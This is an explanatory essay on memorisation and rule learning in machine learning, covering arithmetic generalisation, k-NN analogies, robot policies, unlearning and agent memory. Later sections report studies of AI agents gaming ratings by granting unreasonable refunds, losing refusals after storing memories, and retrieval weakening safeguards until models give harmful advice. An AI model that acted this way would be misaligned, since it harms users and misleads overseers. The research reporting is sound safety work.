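Training the model to write out each digit's calculation changed which problems it failed. With the square from 40 to 60 removed from the training data, the model could solve 42 + 43 but not 47 + 48. Both need 4 + 4 in the tens column, and the model had seen 4 + 4 many times in the units column of other problems. But 47 + 48 also needs a carried 1, and nothing carries into the units column, so 4 + 4 + 1 occurred only in the removed square. The model had learned a procedure made of small steps, and it failed on problems that needed a step it had not seen.

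Hu and colleagues then put a short program for addition in the prompt and trained models to quote and follow it line by line. After training on numbers of up to five digits, Llama-2-7B added nine-digit numbers with 91.1% accuracy, compared with less than 40% when trained only on written-out calculations. GPT-3.5 exceeded 95% accuracy on twelve-digit numbers after only 100 training examples.

These models are several generations old, so the results are weak evidence of how well current models add. The test design still matters, because a random split would have hidden the problem completely. *Reasoning is Periodicity?* (2025) reuses this design to compare network architectures. An eager learner need not have these holes. A straight-line fit to the values of a and b would have filled the hole for ordinary addition exactly, but GPT-2 receives numbers as tokens, and its design does not encode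 that 50 is next to 51.

### Rules from weights, examples from context

An experiment two years earlier had suggested the opposite. *Transformers generalize differently from information stored in context vs weights* (Chan, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2022) used a "partial exposure" test, in which a learner sees three of the four combinations of two features and has to classify the fourth. The table gives a version with coloured shapes and invented labels.

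| Object | Label | Seen by the learner? |
|---|---|---|
| Purple circle | fep | Yes |
| Purple diamond | fep | Yes |
| Green diamond | dax | Yes |
| Green circle | ? | No |

Colour alone accounts for all three labels, so a learner that uses the simplest rule calls the green circle a dax. A learner that compares whole objects should choose each label about half the time, because the green circle shares its colour with a dax and its shape with a fep.

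Chan and colleagues trained small transformers on artificial data of this kind. When the three combinations were in the training data, so that the model had to answer from its weights, it followed the rule every time. When the combinations were instead in the prompt of a model trained to learn from its prompt, that model split its answers evenly between the two labels.

The results for language models were less clear-cut. A model with 70 billion parameters partly followed the rule when the examples were in its prompt, while one with 1 billion behaved almost exactly as if it only compared examples. Chan and colleagues suspect that large models learn to follow rules because language has many sparse rules. In support of this, a small transformer also learned to apply rules from its prompt after training on sequences that required it.

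The test comes from Dasgupta, Grant and Griffiths (2022), in *Distinguishing rule- and exemplar-based generalization in learning systems*, who adapted it from experiments on people. They also ran a second condition without the purple circle, so that the learner never saw a circle before the test. Their measure of reliance on examples is

accuracy without the purple circle − accuracy with it.

The purple circle gives a rule learner more evidence that shape doesn't matter, so the learner should score about zero. A learner that compares examples does worse after seeing a circle with the wrong label. In a simple two-dimensional task, a linear classifier scored about zero and a similarity-based method scored high. Ordinary neural networks scored in between, and larger ones relied more on examples.

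### Why the two results can both hold

"Rule-based" means something different in each experiment. Chan's transformers had to ignore one feature, which was also the simplest way to fit the training data. Hu's models had to combine two numbers exactly, and many functions that get 95% of the grid right are wrong in the middle of the square. Training did not penalise those functions, because no training answer depended on the missing sums.

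A network may do better when other answers depend on the missing case. In *Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen*, Gray (2026) trained two-layer transformers to predict a row of cells, each 0 or 1. A cell's next value is 1 if the cell and its two neighbours contain an odd number of ones. Gray removed the answer for one of the eight possible three-cell patterns from the training signal.

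Nearest neighbours always fail on the missing pattern. Suppose it is 111, which should produce 1. The closest patterns are 110, 101 and 011, and all produce 0. Gray proved that the same failure affects every method whose weights simply fall as the number of differing cells rises.

The transformers could still recover the missing answer because they predicted four steps in a row. A wrong value for 111 made later values wrong too, and training did correct those later errors. Only 8 of 80 runs recovered the answer after 50 passes through the data, although 47 of 60 runs on the harder patterns did so with longer training. On a related rule, none of ten models succeeded when they predicted a single step. Gray's result rules out the claim that transformers can only interpolate between similar examples, but it doesn't show how often large language models do more than that.

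Other work suggests that the outcome depends heavily on the training data. In *Internalized Experience*, Long, Dai and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a small language model on records of actions in simulated worlds, then asked it which actions were possible in new situations. Using records from 1,600 starting points instead of 50, with the same number of training steps, raised accuracy from 39.0% to 61.8%. Increasing the number of action types from 5 to 20 made the same rules harder to learn, and accuracy in predicting the effects of the five shared types fell from 98.7% to 47.7%.

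Training on a second rule can also help or hinder a model in learning the first. *Capability and Interpretability of Transformers on Multi-task Recurrence* (2026) reports that a transformer could learn one rule from 30% of its examples, but failed when training also included 5% of another rule's examples. In a different combination, 30% of one rule's examples were enough only when training also included half of the other rule's examples.

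Success on familiar rules can hide such failures. *A Study of Rule Omission in Raven's Progressive Matrices* (2025) trained models on visual puzzles with some of the rules left out. One model solved about 93% of puzzles based on rules from its training data, but only 47% when one rule had been missing from that data and 31% when two had.

A network can also fall between following rules and recalling cases. *Transformers perform adaptive partial pooling* (2026) found that a transformer's next-word predictions draw more on other contexts when the current context is rare. With more training, the predictions draw less on other contexts and come to rely on the current one even when it is among the rarest.

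### Why an accurate learner may have to memorise

Memorising might seem to be a failure to generalise. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, argued that for many kinds of data, the most accurate learner has to do it. His definition compares two training runs. For an example with input xᵢ and label yᵢ,

memorisation = P(correct on xᵢ after training on all the data) − P(correct on xᵢ after training without example i).

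The pump records from the earlier workshop show how memorisation differs from storage. A program that uses the single nearest neighbour stores all five records. But when the earlier check removed each record in turn, the program chose the wrong fix only for E, so E has a memorisation score of 1 and the other four score 0. E also scores 1 with the eager rule learner AQR, because AQR builds a rule around that record.

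Feldman's argument concerns records like E. In long-tailed data, a few kinds of example are common and many are rare, so a dataset of n examples contains many kinds that appear only once. Some of these have a frequency of about 1/n, so a similar query may well come up again. Others are so rare that a similar query probably never will. A learner can't tell from a single example which group it belongs to, so it has to memorise both groups to be right about the first.

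He gives figures for 50,000 examples drawn from 50,000 possible kinds, where the ith most common kind has a frequency proportional to 1/i. About 17% of the examples are the only one of their kind. Failing to fit one of these examples raises the learner's expected error by at least 0.47/n, where n is the number of examples. With ten equally common classes, the best achievable error rate is about 15%, and a learner that fitted none of these examples would have an error rate about 7 percentage points higher.

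Even a wrong label can be worth memorising if it was the most likely label given everything else the learner knew. The learner should ignore a label that many similar examples contradict. Feldman's model thus leads to much the same advice as the comparison of expected losses for pump E.

Some experimental evidence comes from differentially private training, which strictly limits how much any one example can affect a model. Feldman cites a test in which this lowered accuracy from 99.2% to 98% on handwritten digits and from 92.8% to 82.7% on photographs of house numbers. Private training also adds noise, so lost memorisation may not explain the whole drop. His theory predicts that accuracy will drop mostly for rare groups, such as hospital patients with unusual conditions.

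The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) says it is unclear how far the theory's results extend to typical datasets, and warns that memorising does harm when many labels are wrong. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025), however, argues that memorised rare examples can also help a model with new combinations of rare features.

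### How much language models memorise

A language model can reproduce a passage without having memorised it. For example, it can write the correct value of 2¹⁰⁰ because it saw the number or because it can multiply. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, therefore measured memorisation by compression. The more a model has retained about a text, the fewer bits it takes to encode that text using the model. They subtracted the saving from a reference model, since that part reflects general knowledge of language.

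To find how much a model can store, they trained models on random strings, which have no general patterns to learn. The amount stored levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Doubling the numerical precision of the weights raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits, so most of the extra precision was not used for storage.

The models Morris and colleagues tested had at most 1.5 billion parameters. If their estimate of capacity per parameter holds for a model with 8 billion, that model can store about 3.6 gigabytes. One model of this size was trained on 15 trillion tokens, or roughly 7 terabytes of text, so it could have stored at most about 0.05% of its training data word for word. On ordinary text, Morris and colleagues found that models memorised until they reached capacity and then shifted towards general patterns. As the dataset grew, it also became harder to tell whether an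 average text had been part of it. A model may still have completely memorised a text that is rare or often repeated.

Estimates of capacity vary with the method. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) gives 2 to 4 bits per parameter, with the lower figure based on artificial facts. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) measured about 0.8 bits per parameter when small transformers had to memorise random labels. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) reports at least 2 bits per parameter for one adapter, a small set of trainable weights added to a finished model.

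### Documents behind facts and documents behind reasoning

Capacity limits what a model can retain, but does not determine what it uses for a particular answer. In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) estimated how much each of 5 million training documents had raised or lowered the probability of each answer a model gave. They studied two models from Cohere, with 7 and 35 billion parameters, and compared 40 factual questions with 40 simple mathematical ones, such as finding the slope of a line.

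For factual questions, the answer appeared among the 500 most influential documents 55% of the time with the smaller model and 30% with the larger one. Answers to mathematical questions almost never appeared there, even when they were somewhere in the 5 million documents. The influential documents for these questions tended to show how to solve that type of problem, often in computer code. A document that helped with one slope question usually helped with others, whereas factual questions mostly relied on different documents from one another.

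This looks more like a learned procedure than a search for a similar solved problem. The evidence is limited, though, because the documents were a small sample of the training data, the influence scores are approximations, and the mathematical tasks were ones the models already solved at least 80% of the time. Models may rely more on similar cases when they are less sure of the procedure.

The findings are compatible with Hu's. Cohere's models wrote out their steps and had seen each kind of step in many documents. GPT-2 could also combine familiar steps when it wrote them out, but it failed on steps that were missing from its training data. A model can therefore apply a general procedure and still need to have seen each part of it in training.

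### How a network can work as a lookup

Transformers have a component that closely resembles k-NN. In the attention layers, each token produces a query vector q, which the network compares with a key vector kᵢ for every token it can read. Each of those tokens also has a value vector vᵢ, and the output is a weighted average:

output = Σ αᵢ vᵢ, where αᵢ = exp(q·kᵢ/√d) / Σⱼ exp(q·kⱼ/√d)

and d is the number of entries in each key. If all the keys have the same length, a larger product q·kᵢ means that the key is closer to the query, so the formula is a form of distance-weighted averaging.

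In the pump example, the proposed repair depends on how sharply the weights fall with distance. Suppose a program weights each record by exp(−distance/τ), then divides by the total. With τ = 0.1, pump E receives 99% of the weight and the program proposes realigning the shaft. With τ = 1, E receives only 33% and the two bearing repairs together receive 36%, so the program proposes a new bearing. In attention, training affects the sharpness by changing the size of the queries and keys.

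The comparison with k-NN applies most directly to the prompt, because the keys and values come from the text the model is processing. Attention lets a language model use a retrieved case. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) describes attention as retrieving relevant vectors from the context, but notes that researchers don't yet know how the layers work together to adapt to what they retrieve.

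A similar account exists for knowledge in the weights. *Towards In-Parameter Memory Augmentation for Large Language Models* (Huang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) summarises evidence that the feed-forward layers, which process each token separately, behave like a store of keys and values. When an input matches a learned key, the layer adds the corresponding value to its output. Training fixes these keys and values, but a pair need not correspond to a single training example.

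Both accounts allow for a transformer to compute more than averages of what it has stored. The feed-forward layers are nonlinear, and Gray constructed a single standard transformer block that computes an exact logical rule on three neighbouring cells.

### The kernel-machine argument

Pedro Domingos, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, argued more broadly in 2020 that every model trained by gradient descent, the standard way to train a neural network, is approximately a kernel machine. A kernel machine keeps its training examples and predicts from a weighted sum of their similarities to the query.

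A model with one weight shows the idea. Let the prediction be wx, with w starting at 0, and take one training step of size 0.1 on the examples (1, 2) and (2, 4), using half the squared error as the loss. The new weight is

w = 0.1 × (1×2 + 2×4) = 1.0,

so the prediction at x = 3 is 3.0. A lazy program could keep both examples and define similarity as the product of two inputs. Its prediction would be

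0.1 × (2 × (1×3) + 4 × (2×3)) = 3.0.

The two programs do the same sum in a different order. The eager one adds up the examples before the query arrives, and the lazy one does so afterwards.

For a larger network, Domingos tracked the prediction through the whole of training. Each example i changes the weights, which changes the prediction for x in proportion to

Kₜ(x, xᵢ) = ∇y(x) · ∇y(xᵢ),

where ∇y(x) lists how the prediction for x would respond to a small change in each weight at time t. Two inputs are similar if they respond to the same weights. If training takes very small steps, the final prediction is

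y(x) = y₀(x) − Σᵢ ∫ L′ᵢ(t) Kₜ(x, xᵢ) dt.

Here y₀ is the prediction before training, and L′ᵢ is the slope of the loss on example i.

The formula is correct, but the result is a kernel machine only in a loose sense. An ordinary kernel machine has a fixed measure of similarity and gives each example a fixed weight. In a neural network, the similarity Kₜ changes throughout training, and an example's contribution can't be separated into a fixed weight and a fixed similarity. One exception is the "lazy training" described by Chizat and colleagues, in which Kₜ stays almost constant.

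The formula also doesn't show that a network compares surface features. Two sums with no digits in common could count as similar because both require a carry, so training on either would change the same weights. Gray's proof doesn't apply to such similarity, because it covers only measures that depend on how many cells differ. The formula holds both for a network that has learned a rule and for one that has memorised its data, so it can't be used to distinguish them.

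No one can recover the examples from the final weights, either. In the one-weight model, training on the single example (1, 10) would also give w = 1.0. Writing the prediction as a sum over cases requires the training data and a record of how the weights changed.

### Robots that repeat their demonstrations

The comparison is more direct in robotics, because researchers can check whether a robot's movements match a recorded demonstration. A diffusion policy is a neural network that starts with random numbers and gradually refines them into a sequence of movements, guided by camera images. Developers typically train a policy with over 100 million parameters on only 50 to 200 demonstrations.

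In *Demystifying Diffusion Policies*, He, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained such a policy to pick up a cup, using 30 demonstrations with the cup in different places. They left a square in the middle of the workspace empty, much like the hole in Hu's grid. Their score for a new movement is

1 − (distance to the closest demonstration) / (distance between the two closest demonstrations).

A movement halfway between two demonstrations scores 0.5, and an exact repeat scores 1.

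When the cup stood between two training positions, the robot closely repeated one of the demonstrations instead of blending the two movements. It did the same when the researchers replaced a camera image with a picture of a cat or a dog, making a competent-looking movement that was unrelated to the image.

He and colleagues then built an explicit lookup table. Their program embeds the current images, finds the closest stored moment and plays back the movements that followed it. In the cup task it performed as well as the diffusion policy, taking 0.009 seconds per decision instead of 2.65 and occupying 45.5 megabytes instead of 5.3 gigabytes. It can also reject an input when the closest match is too far away. In one test with only camera images as input, it flagged all seven altered scenes with a strict threshold and two with a looser one.

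With so few demonstrations, memorising may be the best a large network can do. In a toy problem, He and colleagues found that a large diffusion model trained on 20 points reproduced those points, while the same model trained on 100,000 learned the shape the points came from. Precise tasks are also difficult to do by lookup. *Much Ado About Noising* (2025) reports that a nearest-neighbour policy succeeded only 12% of the time on Tool-Hang, which requires precise contact, and concludes that a lookup table can't explain the success of trained policies on that task.

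Retrieval did better in a larger comparison. *How Much of Your VLA is kNN* (Grachev, LaRocque and Moured, 2026) tested nine vision-language-action models, which take camera images and a written instruction and produce robot movements. The tests used LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks, and LIBERO-Plus, which changes features such as the camera angle, the lighting, the wording of the instruction or the robot's starting position. The k-NN program averaged the movements from several demonstrations, using weights of the same form as attention weights. The table gives success rates for some of the systems.

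| System | LIBERO | LIBERO-Plus |
|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 97.7% | 85.5% |
| MolmoAct2 | 97.5% | 82.6% |
| k-NN, using images, instruction, robot position and timing | 91.7% | 82.4% |
| k-NN, comparing images only | 88.7% | 75.5% |
| X-VLA | 94.5% | 64.5% |
| π0-FAST | 90.6% | 25.7% |

The fuller k-NN program's success rate fell by 9.3 percentage points when the scenes were altered, less than that of any trained model, and it still beat seven of the nine trained models. This is some of the best evidence that retrieval can be more robust, but the novelty was limited because LIBERO-Plus keeps the tasks the same, so the stored movements remain broadly suitable. The program also depended on the quality of its store and embedding. Success on the standard tasks fell to 77.4% with a tenth of the demonstrations, to 57.2% when it compared raw pixels, and to 78.6% when it copied a single neighbour.

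The trained models also stayed close to their demonstrations. Every model that Grachev and colleagues could compare this way produced movements closer to a training demonstration than the movements in new human demonstrations were. π0-FAST's weakness seems to be in choosing a movement after recognising a scene. A k-NN search of the demonstrations using π0-FAST's internal representation succeeded on 74.0% of the altered tasks, nearly three times the model's own rate.

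### Moving retrieved text into the weights

If a network's weights can hold cases, a developer can try to put them there deliberately. Searching a store and reading the results takes time on every query, so material that many queries need may be more efficient to keep in the weights.

In *From Lookups to Lessons*, Han, He and colleagues (2026) use retrieval only during training. Their method, ResMem, runs two copies of the same language model on a passage from Wikipedia. One copy, the teacher, also receives related passages found by a search. The other copy receives only the original passage, and a separate memory network adjusts its predictions. Training changes this network until the adjusted predictions resemble the teacher's. At query time, the model and memory network run without any search.

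On five sets of factual questions, ResMem raised the average score for overlap with the correct answer from 32.83 to 34.48 out of 100, a small gain for adding a 1.5-billion-parameter memory to a 7-billion-parameter model. Its main advantage over an earlier method, which trained the memory to imitate a kNN-LM's store, was that it turned 21% fewer correct answers into wrong ones. It still made some correct answers wrong, and users have no retrieved passage to check those answers against.

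Zhang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Cortex*, start from a document or other text that helps a model when it is in the prompt. The model writes questions for which the text might be useful and answers them with the text in view. Training then adds new weights to the feed-forward layers until the model gives similar answers without the text. Two scores measure the result:

consolidation = (score after the update − original score) / (score with the text in the prompt − original score)

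retention = score on unrelated questions after the update / original score on those questions.

After 50 successive changes of fact in a 14-billion-parameter model, Cortex had a consolidation of 88.9% and a retention of 99.8%, compared with 22.7% and 96.0% for AlphaEdit, an earlier method for editing facts. If a model scored 20% at first and 80% with the text in its prompt, a consolidation of 88.9% would mean a score of about 73% after the update.

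Cortex generates its practice questions before real ones arrive, so, like data augmentation, it relies on a guess about how the text will be used. If the guess misses a use, the model may be unable to answer questions of that kind later. It can't go back to the original text because the test doesn't allow it to keep past texts.

### What a separate store still allows

Huang and colleagues describe the trade-off in similar terms. Text memories are easy to inspect and revise, but reading them takes more computation as they get longer. Memories in the weights take less computation to reuse. Some intermediate methods turn each document into its own adapter, which the system attaches when it is needed for a query.

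| Task | Separate text store | One adapter per document | Knowledge merged into the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| List the cases | Read the index | List the adapters | No list exists |
| Add a case | Save a record | Train or generate an adapter | Train the model further and check for side effects |
| Remove a case | Delete the record | Delete the adapter | Requires machine unlearning or retraining |
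| Inspect a case | Read it | Question the model with the adapter attached | Question the model |

These differences remain even when a network behaves exactly like a lookup table. The diffusion policy and the lookup table in He's work repeat the same 30 demonstrations. An engineer can delete an unsafe demonstration from the table, and the robot will use the next closest one, but the diffusion policy has no entry to delete.

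Questioning the model about a case is also a weaker check than reading the case directly. The retention score for Cortex covers only the unrelated questions its developers chose. An update could change the model's answer to another question, and nobody would know until a user asked it.

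## Tracing, correcting and deleting what a system has learned

Suppose an engineer discovers that the technician ticked "realign shaft" in the record for pump E when the real fault was a worn bearing. In the case-based system, the engineer can see that the advice for the sixth pump came from E, correct the entry and run the query again. The program now proposes a new bearing. With the rule learner AQR, someone must rerun the training to remove the rule for hot, vibrating pumps, but with five records that takes only a moment. A large neural network has no entry for E, and training it again can take months. Its developers have to estimate how E changed the weights and then try to undo the change.

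### Estimating and removing one record's influence

A record's influence is the difference between a model trained with it and a model trained without it. Training-data attribution tries to estimate that difference without a second training run.

A small example shows how the estimate can go wrong. A workshop predicts the hours a repair will take from the number of worn parts, x, using the formula wx. It has three records, (1, 2), (2, 4) and (3, 12). Every part takes two hours, so the last record should be (3, 6), but a clerk mistyped it. The weight that fits the three records best, by least squares, is

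w = Σxᵢyᵢ / Σxᵢ² = 46/14 = 3.29.

Retraining without the third record gives 10/5, or 2, which is correct. A common shortcut, the influence function, estimates the new weight from the old model alone:

w₋ᵢ ≈ w + ∇Lᵢ(w)/H,

where ∇Lᵢ(w) is the slope of the loss on record i and H is the curvature of the total loss. Using half the squared error as the loss, the slope is −6.43 and H is 14, so the estimated weight is 2.83. The shortcut finds only about a third of the true change.

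The estimate falls short because H still includes the bad record, which supplies 9 of the 14. If the workshop had thousands of similar records, removing one would barely change H and the estimate would be close. The method is therefore least accurate for an unusual record that has a large effect by itself, which is often the kind an investigator wants to find. For a language model with a billion weights, H has 10¹⁸ entries, so researchers have to simplify it heavily. Ruis and colleagues also scored only a sample of the training documents, so their results could not have included a faulty document outside that sample.

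The table gives predictions for a repair with four worn parts, which should take 8 hours.

| System | With the bad record | After deleting it | After correcting it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single nearest record | 12 | 4 | 6 |
| Formula wx, retrained | 13.1 | 8 | 8 |
| Formula wx, adjusted by the influence estimate | 13.1 | 11.3 | – |

The store of cases is the easiest to repair, but its repaired answers are not as good as those of the retrained formula, which gives the right answer because it has the right form and can extrapolate.

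Removing a record's influence from a trained model is called machine unlearning. The only exact method is to retrain without the record. Developers can reduce the computation this takes by dividing the data among, say, 20 smaller models and combining their answers, so that they need to retrain only one after a deletion. Each model then learns from a twentieth of the data, which is likely to reduce accuracy, especially on rare cases.

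Approximate methods adjust the finished model. One takes training steps that raise the loss on the record to be forgotten. In the example, these steps lower w from 3.29 towards 2, but they would continue past 2 because the loss on (3, 12) keeps rising as w falls. The record alone doesn't show where to stop, so developers also train on data they want the model to remember and check that its other answers haven't changed. Even then, a model can stop giving an answer without losing the information behind it, and a rephrased question or a little more training may bring the answer back.

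The survey *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) notes that setting an expiry date is much harder for an experience in an agent's weights than for a stored record. It also notes that edits that successfully change one fact can damage unrelated abilities.

*Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of how incomplete a repair to the weights can be. Models that trained on coding tasks they had written themselves became less safe, although the data contained nothing openly harmful. Extra safety training raised one model's rate of safe responses from 59.5% to only 62.75%, still below its original level. The researchers had no identifiable bad example to remove, so they could only train against the unsafe behaviour.

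### How agents repeat stored mistakes

A false record in a store can do more harm the longer it stays there, because an agent that follows it may store the result as a new case. Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, measured this in three GPT-4o-mini agents. One wrote code to answer questions about health records, one planned a car's path, and one identified attacks on networks of connected devices. The more a new task resembled a retrieved one, the more the agent's output resembled the stored output. Xiong and colleagues call this "experience-following", which makes good cases useful but applies equally to bad ones.

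The table shows how the agents performed under four policies for adding cases. All four policies started from the same memory.

| What the agent added to its memory | Health records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 16.9% | 40.5% | 60.3% |
| Every attempt | 13.0% | 32.5% | 60.0% |
| Attempts that a language model approved | 31.4% | 37.0% | 60.7% |
| Attempts that matched the known answer | 38.9% | 50.9% | 63.3% |

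All three agents did worse when they stored everything than when they stored nothing new, though the third did only slightly worse. Strict filtering was the best policy throughout, but it used known answers in place of a human reviewer. An organisation with known answers for every task would have little need for the agent, so the language model's approval is a more realistic filter. On the driving task, the agent did worse with that filter than with a fixed memory.

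To separate the effect of stored errors from the effect of having more cases, Xiong and colleagues reran the driving test with the same retrieved cases but replaced each stored path with the correct one. The agent performed better from the start. Without strict filtering, the performance gap between the real and corrected memories grew as the agent continued, as would be expected if errors were spreading from case to case.

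Filtering by outcome works only if the recorded outcome measures what the developers care about. Shao and colleagues simulated 100 rounds of customer service by an agent that stored its past interactions. The agent's behaviour was stable until it granted an unreasonable refund between rounds 50 and 60 and received a high rating. By round 60 its safety had collapsed, because it had begun to treat refunds as the way to earn good ratings. An outcome filter would have kept the refund case because of its high rating.

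They also wrote 40 test situations in sales, customer service, medicine and finance, each with a history that made a harmful shortcut look successful. In the medical example, past patients had responded well to reassurance, and Gemini 2.5 Pro advised a user who had been shot to breathe deeply. Seven models made such unsafe choices 71.8% of the time on average, and none did so without memory. Because the histories were designed to mislead, this figure measures how readily the models follow a bad precedent and gives little indication of how often they would meet one.

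Summaries can have the same effect as cases. A coding agent based on Qwen3-Coder-480B refused 99.4% of harmful programming requests at first. It then spent three rounds on ordinary software repairs and wrote down its strategies. With those strategies in its prompt, it refused only 54.4%. Telling the agent to treat its memories as reference material and make its own decision raised the refusal rate to 66.9%. The same instruction lowered the rate of unsafe choices in the other test from 71.8% to 51.4%.

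The instruction only partly fixed the problem, but deleting the coding agent's memory would have fixed it completely. The agent's weights had not changed, so deletion would have restored its original behaviour, though it would also have removed any useful strategies the agent had learned. The self-trained model's developers could restore its old behaviour only if they had kept a copy of the old weights, and going back to those would undo all its later training.

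### Copies that survive a deletion

Deleting a false case does not always remove its effects. Suppose the workshop followed case E and realigned the sixth pump, then stored the repair as case F before anyone had checked the result. If the engineer then deletes E, the next hot, vibrating pump will match F, and the system will give the same bad advice. E's content may also survive in a summary or in the weights of a model trained on the store. Similarly, the first kNN-LM stored its own training text, so deleting a passage from the store would have left whatever the weights had retained of it.

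Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, describe how this happens when agents write general rules. A faulty rule influences what an agent does on a task, the agent stores the trajectory, and a language model later writes a new rule based on that trajectory. The new rule can contain the old mistake even if someone has deleted the original. They break down the probability that one round of rule-writing adds another faulty rule in this way:

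probability = q × α × η.

Let q be the chance that the source trajectories include one produced with a faulty rule in the prompt, α the chance that the new rule is faulty in that case, and η the chance that the store accepts the faulty rule. With values of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5, the probability of adding a faulty rule in this way is qαη, or 6% per round. Deleting the original rule does not remove the trajectories already produced with it. Excluding every trajectory that the rule could have affected reduces q to zero, and rejecting every faulty new rule reduces η to zero, but a developer must first be able to identify those trajectories or rules.

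To find the affected trajectories, a system has to record which memories were in the prompt each time the agent acted. Wang and colleagues kept such records and labelled a rule faulty if the agent's success rate was at least five percentage points lower on tasks where it had retrieved that rule. In most of the six settings, rules descended from a faulty rule were more often faulty themselves, by up to 55 percentage points. This is weak evidence that errors are inherited, because the agent may retrieve the same rules on difficult tasks and fail for other reasons. Deleting everything descended from a bad rule could therefore remove many good records that the rule never influenced.

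Their own remedy resembles JITMEM, which keeps trajectories and discards each task's guidance after use, but their agent sometimes reads the trajectories directly. Discarding the guidance instead of keeping it for later tasks raised success in all four settings tested, from 26.7% to 54.7% for Llama 4 Scout on household tasks and from 92.7% to 96.0% for Qwen3-Coder-Next. This fits Zhang and colleagues' finding that repeatedly rewriting stored lessons spoils them. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that old mistakes can still return through the trajectories.

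A direct test of bad rules found less damage than this theory might suggest. Qwen3-Coder-Next solved 23% of 30 app-operating tasks with no stored rules, 40% with correct rules and 20% with deliberately wrong ones. Compared with using no rules, it solved about one fewer task with the wrong rules and five more with the correct ones. But the test covered only immediate effects, and errors that pass from rule to rule would take longer to appear.

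### Problems that a deleted case used to solve

Removing a case can also leave the system unable to solve a class of problems. A case's coverage is the set of problems that the system can solve with it. In the pump store, A and B cover much the same problems, so the workshop could delete A and lose little. If E is a true record, it is the only case that covers hot, vibrating pumps, and without it the system would choose the wrong repair for them.

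Barry Smyth and Mark Keane proposed two deletion strategies in 1995 that take account of this. Stocker explains that they considered a case base's competence, meaning which problems it can solve, while others had treated deletion purely as a way to keep the system fast. Coverage depends on what else is in the store, so a developer has to recalculate it after each deletion. Either A or B can be deleted safely while the other remains, but deleting both would leave no bearing repairs.

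Some simpler policies ignore coverage. Xiong and colleagues tested one that removes cases the agent has rarely retrieved in a recent period, and another that removes cases with a poor record. The second policy waits until the agent has retrieved a case more than n times, then deletes it if

(1/f) Σ Φⱼ ≤ β,

where f is the number of retrievals, Φⱼ is the score of the agent's attempt on the jth occasion and β is a threshold. Together the two policies cut the health-record agent's memory from 1,012 cases to 248 and raised its accuracy from 38.9% to 42.9%. When a language model did the scoring, the second policy lowered the network agent's accuracy from 60.7% to 53.1%, probably because the model misjudged attempts and deleted good cases.

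The improvement in average accuracy is encouraging, but accuracy on rare problems could still have fallen. An agent seldom retrieves cases that cover rare problems, so the first policy would tend to delete them. If E came up once a year, the policy could delete it long before the workshop needed it again. Before deleting a case, a cautious developer would rerun the queries it had answered. If a record was false and the right answer was known, the developer would correct the record instead of deleting it.

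### What a retrieved case leaves unexplained

In k-NN, the retrieved cases fully determine the answer, so an engineer who traces a mistake to a case has found the cause. A language model given retrieved cases also draws on its weights, so its answer may not come from those cases. The engineer can check by removing the suspect case and asking the same question again, several times if the model's answers vary. If the mistake persists, correcting the case will not fix it.

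Research on harmful requests shows how much a model's weights can contribute to its answers. An, Zhang and Dredze (2025), in *RAG LLMs are Not Safer*, put 5,592 harmful questions to eleven models, with and without passages from Wikipedia. They told the models to answer only from the passages. Retrieval substantially changed the share of unsafe answers for eight models, mostly increasing it. Llama 3 8B gave unsafe answers to 0.3% of the questions without retrieval and 9.2% with it.

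Harmful passages explain only part of this increase. About 95% of the retrieved sets contained no harmful answer, and with those sets Llama 3 8B still answered unsafely 7.9% of the time. In some examples that An and colleagues examined, the model put harmless information to harmful use. For example, it turned a passage about police tracking cars by GPS into advice on avoiding pursuit. In others, it ignored the instruction and added its own knowledge. An and colleagues suspect that safety training, which mostly uses questions without documents, does not fully carry over to summarising sources. The effect varied widely between models. With harmless passages, GPT-4o's rate of unsafe answers rose from 3.6% to 11.4%, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's only from 0.3% to 0.7%. Gemma 7B seemed to become safer, but it also refused 22% of harmless questions.

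Indira Saravanan and Fraser (2026) found a narrower problem in *RAG-Safety-Bench*, a more controlled test in which they chose the documents themselves so that search quality could not affect the results. They gave five small open models 346 harmful questions in four conditions: with no documents, with a document that contained the answer, with documents on the same topic but without the answer, and with random harmless documents. All five models were least safe when given the document containing the answer. Documents on the same topic but without the answer clearly raised the rate of harmful answers for Qwen 2.5 7B and slightly raised it for Phi-4. The other three models stayed near their original rates or fell below them.

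The models behaved most safely when given random documents, so a longer prompt alone does not cause the problem. But some of that safety was superficial, because the models often declined by saying that the documents lacked the information. Such a model might well answer if a later search found the right page. In one response, Qwen said that the documents did not contain the requested information, then gave harmful instructions anyway. Deleting those documents would not remove the knowledge it used.

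The two studies used different models and different ways of judging harm, and the three automatic judges in the second agreed only moderately with one another. The evidence supports the limited conclusion that harmless documents can weaken some models' safeguards, and that testing a model's safety without retrieval is a poor guide to its safety with retrieval. Anyone who can write to the store can also influence the model's answers.

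### Stored precedents as guidance for AI conduct

Developers often train AI models to follow general principles, such as being helpful or avoiding harm, but a principle may not settle how to respond to a particular request. *Case Repositories* (Feng, Chen and colleagues, 2023) proposes supplementing such principles with a collection of judged examples, much as courts use precedents alongside statutes.

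They worked out the process for requests for legal advice. They began with 33 questions, many from an online forum, including one from the owner of a mobile game company who asked what legal strategy to follow. In six workshops, 20 legal experts discussed which kind of reply would be appropriate, from a refusal to a detailed answer, and which facts would change their minds. For the game company, these included where it operated and whether any players were children. GPT-4 then wrote variations of each question, changing one of these facts each time. In the last step, members of the public rate possible replies to each variation and correct any that make no sense.

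The repository is stored outside the model, so a developer could change a single judgement without retraining, or keep the collection when switching to a new model. But GPT-4 derived the variations from the original questions, as F descends from E. If the experts later decided that they had misjudged a question, someone would also have to review every variation of it.

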